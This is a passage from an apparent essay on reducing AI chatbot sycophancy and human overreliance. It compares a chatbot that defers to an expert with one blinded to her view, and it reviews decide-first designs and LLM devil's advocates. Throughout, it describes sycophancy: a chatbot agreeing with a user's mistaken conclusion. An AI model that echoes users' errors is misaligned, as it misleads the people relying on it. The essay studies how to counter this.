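The deferring chatbot isn't sycophantic by the usual definition, since deferring makes its answers more accurate, but the user learns nothing from them. The blinded chatbot is wrong twice as often, yet it exposes nine out of ten of her mistakes. If an error again counts as ten checks, checking the blinded chatbot's 14 disagreements and leaving the remaining half an error uncorrected adds up to 19 checks, compared with 50 for trusting the deferring chatbot.

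Hiding the expert's view from the chatbot wastes her knowledge only if someone uses the chatbot's answer by itself, such as by passing it to a client or letting an AI agent act on it. If she compares the answer with her own, she can draw on both. This takes patience, though, because in about two-thirds of the cases where the chatbot disagrees with her, she will have been right.

An expert can share the facts she has observed without sharing her conclusion. A blind verifier at the FBI sees the photographs without being told the first examiner's conclusion. Similarly, a doctor could give a chatbot the symptoms and test results without saying which diagnosis she suspects. Her choice of facts may still reveal it if she includes only the results that led her to it. Hiding her view also doesn't help if the chatbot would make the same mistake anyway, as the outside expert did in the Mayfield case.

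### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other remedies try to make the user think harder instead of changing what the AI knows. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that interrupt people's habit of accepting an AI's answer. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's answer. According to a summary in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's answer did, but people liked them less.

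Spillner and colleagues used the same order in their experiment. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, based on grades, family background and finances. In each of 15 cases, participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw an explanation, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

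People spent only about half as long (54%) on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is some of the most direct evidence that people look less carefully after an AI agrees, although part of the extra time after a disagreement must have gone on deciding whether to switch. One of the explanations also contained a hidden instruction telling participants to pick the wrong option, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, but this is weaker evidence because the case was the easiest of the set and nobody saw the instruction next to a disagreement, so we can't tell how much the agreement mattered.

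The longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch when the AI contradicted them. Spillner and colleagues estimate an 18% reduction for each doubling of the time, and suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought about in detail. This could protect them from an AI's bad advice, but it could also make them ignore good advice. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they were only moderately good at telling good advice from bad.

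Making people decide first can therefore help when the AI introduces a mistake, because they have their own answer to compare with the AI's. It helps much less when the AI agrees with a mistake they have already made. The analyst had decided on the price theory before she opened the chatbot, so asking her to type it in first would not have helped. It might have done harm, because a product that passed her answer to a sycophantic model would have given the model something to agree with. This design is safe only if the model gives its final answer before receiving hers.

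A better version could follow the FBI's rule for first examiners, who must write down what the evidence shows before they conclude whose print it is. If the analyst had to enter the date orders began to fall before she could name a cause, she would have to open the log. That would expose her mistake whether or not the chatbot agreed with her.

### Arguing the other side

A devil's advocate argues against a view whether or not it is wrong, so it can raise objections even when the user and the chatbot agree. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play this role in groups that also received a recommendation from a separate AI. It challenged the recommendation in some groups and the majority's opinion in others. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups rely on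 the AI more appropriately. When the AI has endorsed the majority's mistake, either kind of advocate would challenge that mistake and could in principle expose it.

A devil's advocate always objects, so its objection is no evidence that the user is wrong. Users who notice this may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms. Opposition may also help less than independence. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, participants found the rule about half as often with examples that contradicted their guess as with random ones.

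An advocate can help by giving the user something specific to check. If it told the analyst that "customers may have left for other reasons," she would have nothing to check and could dismiss the objection as something an advocate always says. If it argued that a price rise on the 15th can't explain orders lost before the 15th, she could settle the matter in five minutes with the order log. The advocate would have made the same argument if she had been right, and the log would have shown that she was.
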